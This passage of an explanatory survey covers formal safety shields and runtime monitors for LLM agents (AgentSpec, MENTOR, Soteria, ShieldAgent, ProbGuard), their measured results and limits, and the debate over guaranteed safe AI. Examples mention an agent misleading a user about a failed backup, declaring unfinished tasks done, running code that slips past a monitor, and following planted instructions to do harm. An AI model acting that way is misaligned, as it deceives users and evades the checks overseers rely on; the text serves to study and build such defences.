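The reliability of the winning region depends on the accuracy of its model, and that of the learned safe set on its kernel, slope limit and confidence intervals. In its original form, SafeMDP never removes a state from the certified set, so later measurements cannot correct a mistaken certification.

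*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines features of both by computing a safe set in advance from a fixed collection of observed movements instead of a model. If the true dynamics follow the assumed Gaussian process, the computed set lies inside the true safe set with a chosen probability. In a test with two state variables and 100 exact observations, the computed set covered 63% of the true safe set at 90% confidence and 49% at 99.9%. The method does not address how the observations are collected, so engineers need another way to keep the system safe while collecting them.

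## Applying formal safety constraints to language-model agents

A program can check a slope or a water level against a numerical limit, but an agent built on a large language model (LLM) works with less structured material. It receives a request in ordinary language and carries it out by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, query a database or run code. After each call, it reads the result and decides what to do next. Since 2025, several research groups have put monitors and shields between such agents and their tools.

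### What takes the place of actions, rules and models

| Part of a shield | Counterpart in an LLM agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A tool call with its arguments | An argument can be any text or program |
| Specification | Policies and manuals, translated into formulas | The translation can be wrong or incomplete |
| Labels | Facts taken from requests and tool results | Someone or something has to interpret free text |
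| Abstraction | A description of what each tool does, or a model learned from logs | Tools can misbehave, and logs leave things out |

Formal safety constraints are easiest to apply to an agent's tool calls, because each call has a name and a list of arguments, and a program can block it before it takes effect. The agent also affects people through what it writes, which is harder to constrain because a sentence has no comparable list of effects.

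### Deleting a file and misleading a user

Suppose an office assistant must never delete a file outside the folder "drafts". In LTL, with $p$ standing for any file, the rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{delete}(p) \to p \in \mathit{drafts}\big).$$

Before each deletion, a monitor finds the file's actual location and blocks the call if it is outside the folder. The agent can always refrain from deleting, so no earlier choice can force it to break the rule later. Checking one call at a time therefore protects the files as well as solving a full safety game would, and the monitor doesn't need a winning region.

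A monitor can enforce a constraint on deletion only if every deletion passes through it. If the agent can write and run its own code, the monitor has to predict whether the code will delete something, and no procedure can do that correctly for every possible program. The operating system can instead check permissions when the code tries to delete something.

The rule "Never mislead the user" has no such test. Suppose the nightly backup failed, and the assistant tells a user who asks about it, "The backup ran at 3 a.m." The sentence is true, but the user will probably conclude that the files are safe. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and this answer meets that definition. A test for misleading answers would have to refer to what the user already believes and what the user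 will infer, and a log of tool calls records neither. People also disagree about whether some answers are misleading, such as a summary that leaves out a minor risk.

An engineer can substitute a narrower rule, such as "report a backup as successful only if the backup tool returned success". A program can check this rule if the report is a form with fixed fields, but the rule covers only one way of misleading someone. Another language model could judge free text, but nobody can prove that its error rate would be low. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) places rules about the meaning of free text outside the scope of its formal monitor.

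### Rules for single calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that apply while an agent is running. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a rule triggered by a bank transfer can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or ask the language model to reconsider, which leaves the decision with the model.

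AgentSpec reports measured rates but does not prove a safety theorem. In one test, the researchers gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. According to their results table, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share is 91% if we exclude two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended bug. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. The category for deleting sensitive files did not test the rules because the agent refused all 30 instructions.

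In a simulated household, the agent completed no hazardous tasks with the rules in place, compared with up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that they then tested. The results therefore show that the rule language can express useful rules, but give little evidence about dangers that a rule-writer has not foreseen. In the coding tests, the language model o1 wrote rules from a tenth of the cases, and these rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

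### Rules that depend on earlier calls

*AgentSpec* is one of the systems behind the conclusion of *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, that run-time monitors give guarantees for only one step or a short horizon. Many office rules cover a whole task. A travel manual may require an employee to check the distance before booking, forbid flights shorter than 500 kilometres, and require a booking in the end:

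$$\begin{aligned}
&\neg\mathit{book}\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{check}\\
&\mathsf{G}(\mathit{short} \to \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{flight})\\
&\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{booked}
\end{aligned}$$

$\mathsf{W}$, "weak until", is like $\mathsf{U}$ but does not require the distance check ever to happen.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to present the system closest to a classical shield. Language models translate the manual into LTL and into constraints on call arguments, such as ticket class. A program then builds a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. The shield blocks any call after which the agent could no longer guarantee compliance, and it suggests a call that would make progress.

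The game also handles the liveness rule, $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{booked}$, because an office task ends and the agent must mark the end with a "done" call. The shield blocks that call until the trip is booked or the number of calls reaches a preset limit. This stops the agent from declaring an unfinished task complete, but it cannot make the agent book the trip.

Anand and colleagues measured the probability that an agent completes a task in compliance with the manual in all five attempts. With the shield, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on airline tasks, but only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, a difference within the margin of error.

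These are also measured rates. The game matches the formulas exactly, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their translation procedure does not prove that the formulas capture the manual. Another language model turns free-text results into labels such as "under 500 kilometres", so the shield can also act on a wrong label. The shield does not control what the agent writes to a person.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. The language model writes the plan as a graph of steps and conditions. An automated prover then checks that every path through the graph obeys the policy and that the plan cannot get stuck. Suppose an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and before the passenger has flown. The prover rejects a plan that checks the booking time but not whether the passenger has flown.

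The proof relies on a contract for each tool. The contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true of its result. Because the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each call at run time. If a tool's result breaks its contract, the proof no longer applies and the monitor ends the run. The model monitor for a train detects the same kind of mismatch.

In tests with four language models on 207 tasks, no run with Soteria violated a rule. With AgentSpec, 46.5% to 93% of runs had no violations, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, and 56% under the best alternative. On a harder set of file and document tasks, Soteria's success rate was only 9% to 19%.

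The perfect score on rules is expected, because the test counts broken formulas and the monitor blocks every call that would break one. Without the monitor, 20% of GPT-5.4 mini's airline runs and 42% of Gemini 3 Flash's had at least one violation, even with verified plans. He and colleagues also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the guarantee covers the corrected set. The test does not measure how many rules a new translation would miss.

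### Weighted rules and models learned from logs

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, expect some of the extracted rules to be wrong. Their system uses a language model to turn policy documents into LTL rules, then learns a weight $\theta_r$ for each rule $r$ from examples of safe and unsafe actions. It scores a situation by

$$P \propto \exp\Big(\sum_r \theta_r\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the situation satisfies } r]\Big)$$

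and allows an action if taking it scores at least as well as not taking it, give or take a chosen margin. This reduces false alarms from bad rules. It also means that an action can break one rule and still pass because it satisfies others with more weight, which a classical shield would never allow.

The paper reports test results but does not prove a safety guarantee. On recorded web tasks, ShieldAgent classified 91% of cases correctly on average, compared with 83% for the best of three alternatives, and raised false alarms in 4.8% of safe cases. When it gave feedback to a working agent, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51% on the software site GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map site.

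Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, predict violations from logs. Experts choose a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The program counts how often one combination of facts follows another and estimates

$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of observed moves from $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ the number of all moves from $s_i$, and $k_i$ the number of states that could follow. If 30 moves from a state with four possible successors never led to a fire, the estimated probability of a fire at the next step is still $1/34$, or 2.9%. From these estimates the monitor calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold.

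The table shows the results for a simulated household agent.

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

ProbGuard has a theorem that, with enough logs, the estimated probability of staying safe is close to the true one with high confidence, provided that the chosen facts contain everything that affects what happens next. The theorem guarantees an accurate forecast but does not limit harm after the monitor intervenes. The experiments used 30 runs per task, which is too few for the guarantee to apply. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household tasks would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The paper's other tests, on a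 driving simulator, did not involve a language model.

A probabilistic shield models how the environment responds to each action, so it can stay in place when the agent changes. But ProbGuard's model combines the environment with the agent's behaviour, so replacing the language model with a newer version would require new logs.

Logs can also lack the facts that a rule needs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through a formal monitor with rules such as "every destructive action needs an earlier approval". The monitor flagged 70% of the runs in which a planted instruction had led the agent to do harm, but also 29% of 123 ordinary runs. The logs contained no approvals, so a rule that should have allowed approved payments flagged every payment, and the false-alarm rate among ordinary banking runs was 79%. They note that a list of keywords would have done just as well on these data.

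### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes how the system and its environment behave, including every future effect that matters for safety.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
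- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The water-tank shield already has this structure. Its abstraction is the world model, the LTL formula is the specification, and solving the safety game serves as the verifier. The controversy is over whether anyone can build these components for systems that act in the open world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, calls an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive criticisms.

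Harm is hard to specify even when no free text is involved. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun note that an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself may be unacceptable in a hospital and acceptable in a research laboratory. The proposal allows for a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them, so designers could, for instance, require the agent to satisfy both the hospital's rules and the laboratory's instead of choosing between them. This helps when people disagree about known harms, but not when every specification leaves out a harm, because the verifier checks only what someone has written down.

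An adequate world model may also be hard to build. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very difficult to obtain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not require a complete model. It says the necessary detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, and that where possible the model should err on the side of including too many possible behaviours. The tank's shield does this by using a range for the outflow instead of a detailed model of the plumbing. But for a system that gives advice on chemistry, such a cautious model might have to treat almost every answer as potentially harmful, which would make the system useless.

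Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, and a tighter proof would hardly change it.

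Some proponents reply that more capable AI systems will attack weaknesses that engineers can safely leave open today, so a defence has to cover every attack in a stated class, which testing cannot do. They also point out that the verifier's bound can be useful without a full formal proof. The first argument is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not make the world model more accurate. The proposal is most convincing for environments that engineers built themselves, such as a file system, because they can compare the model with the code it describes.
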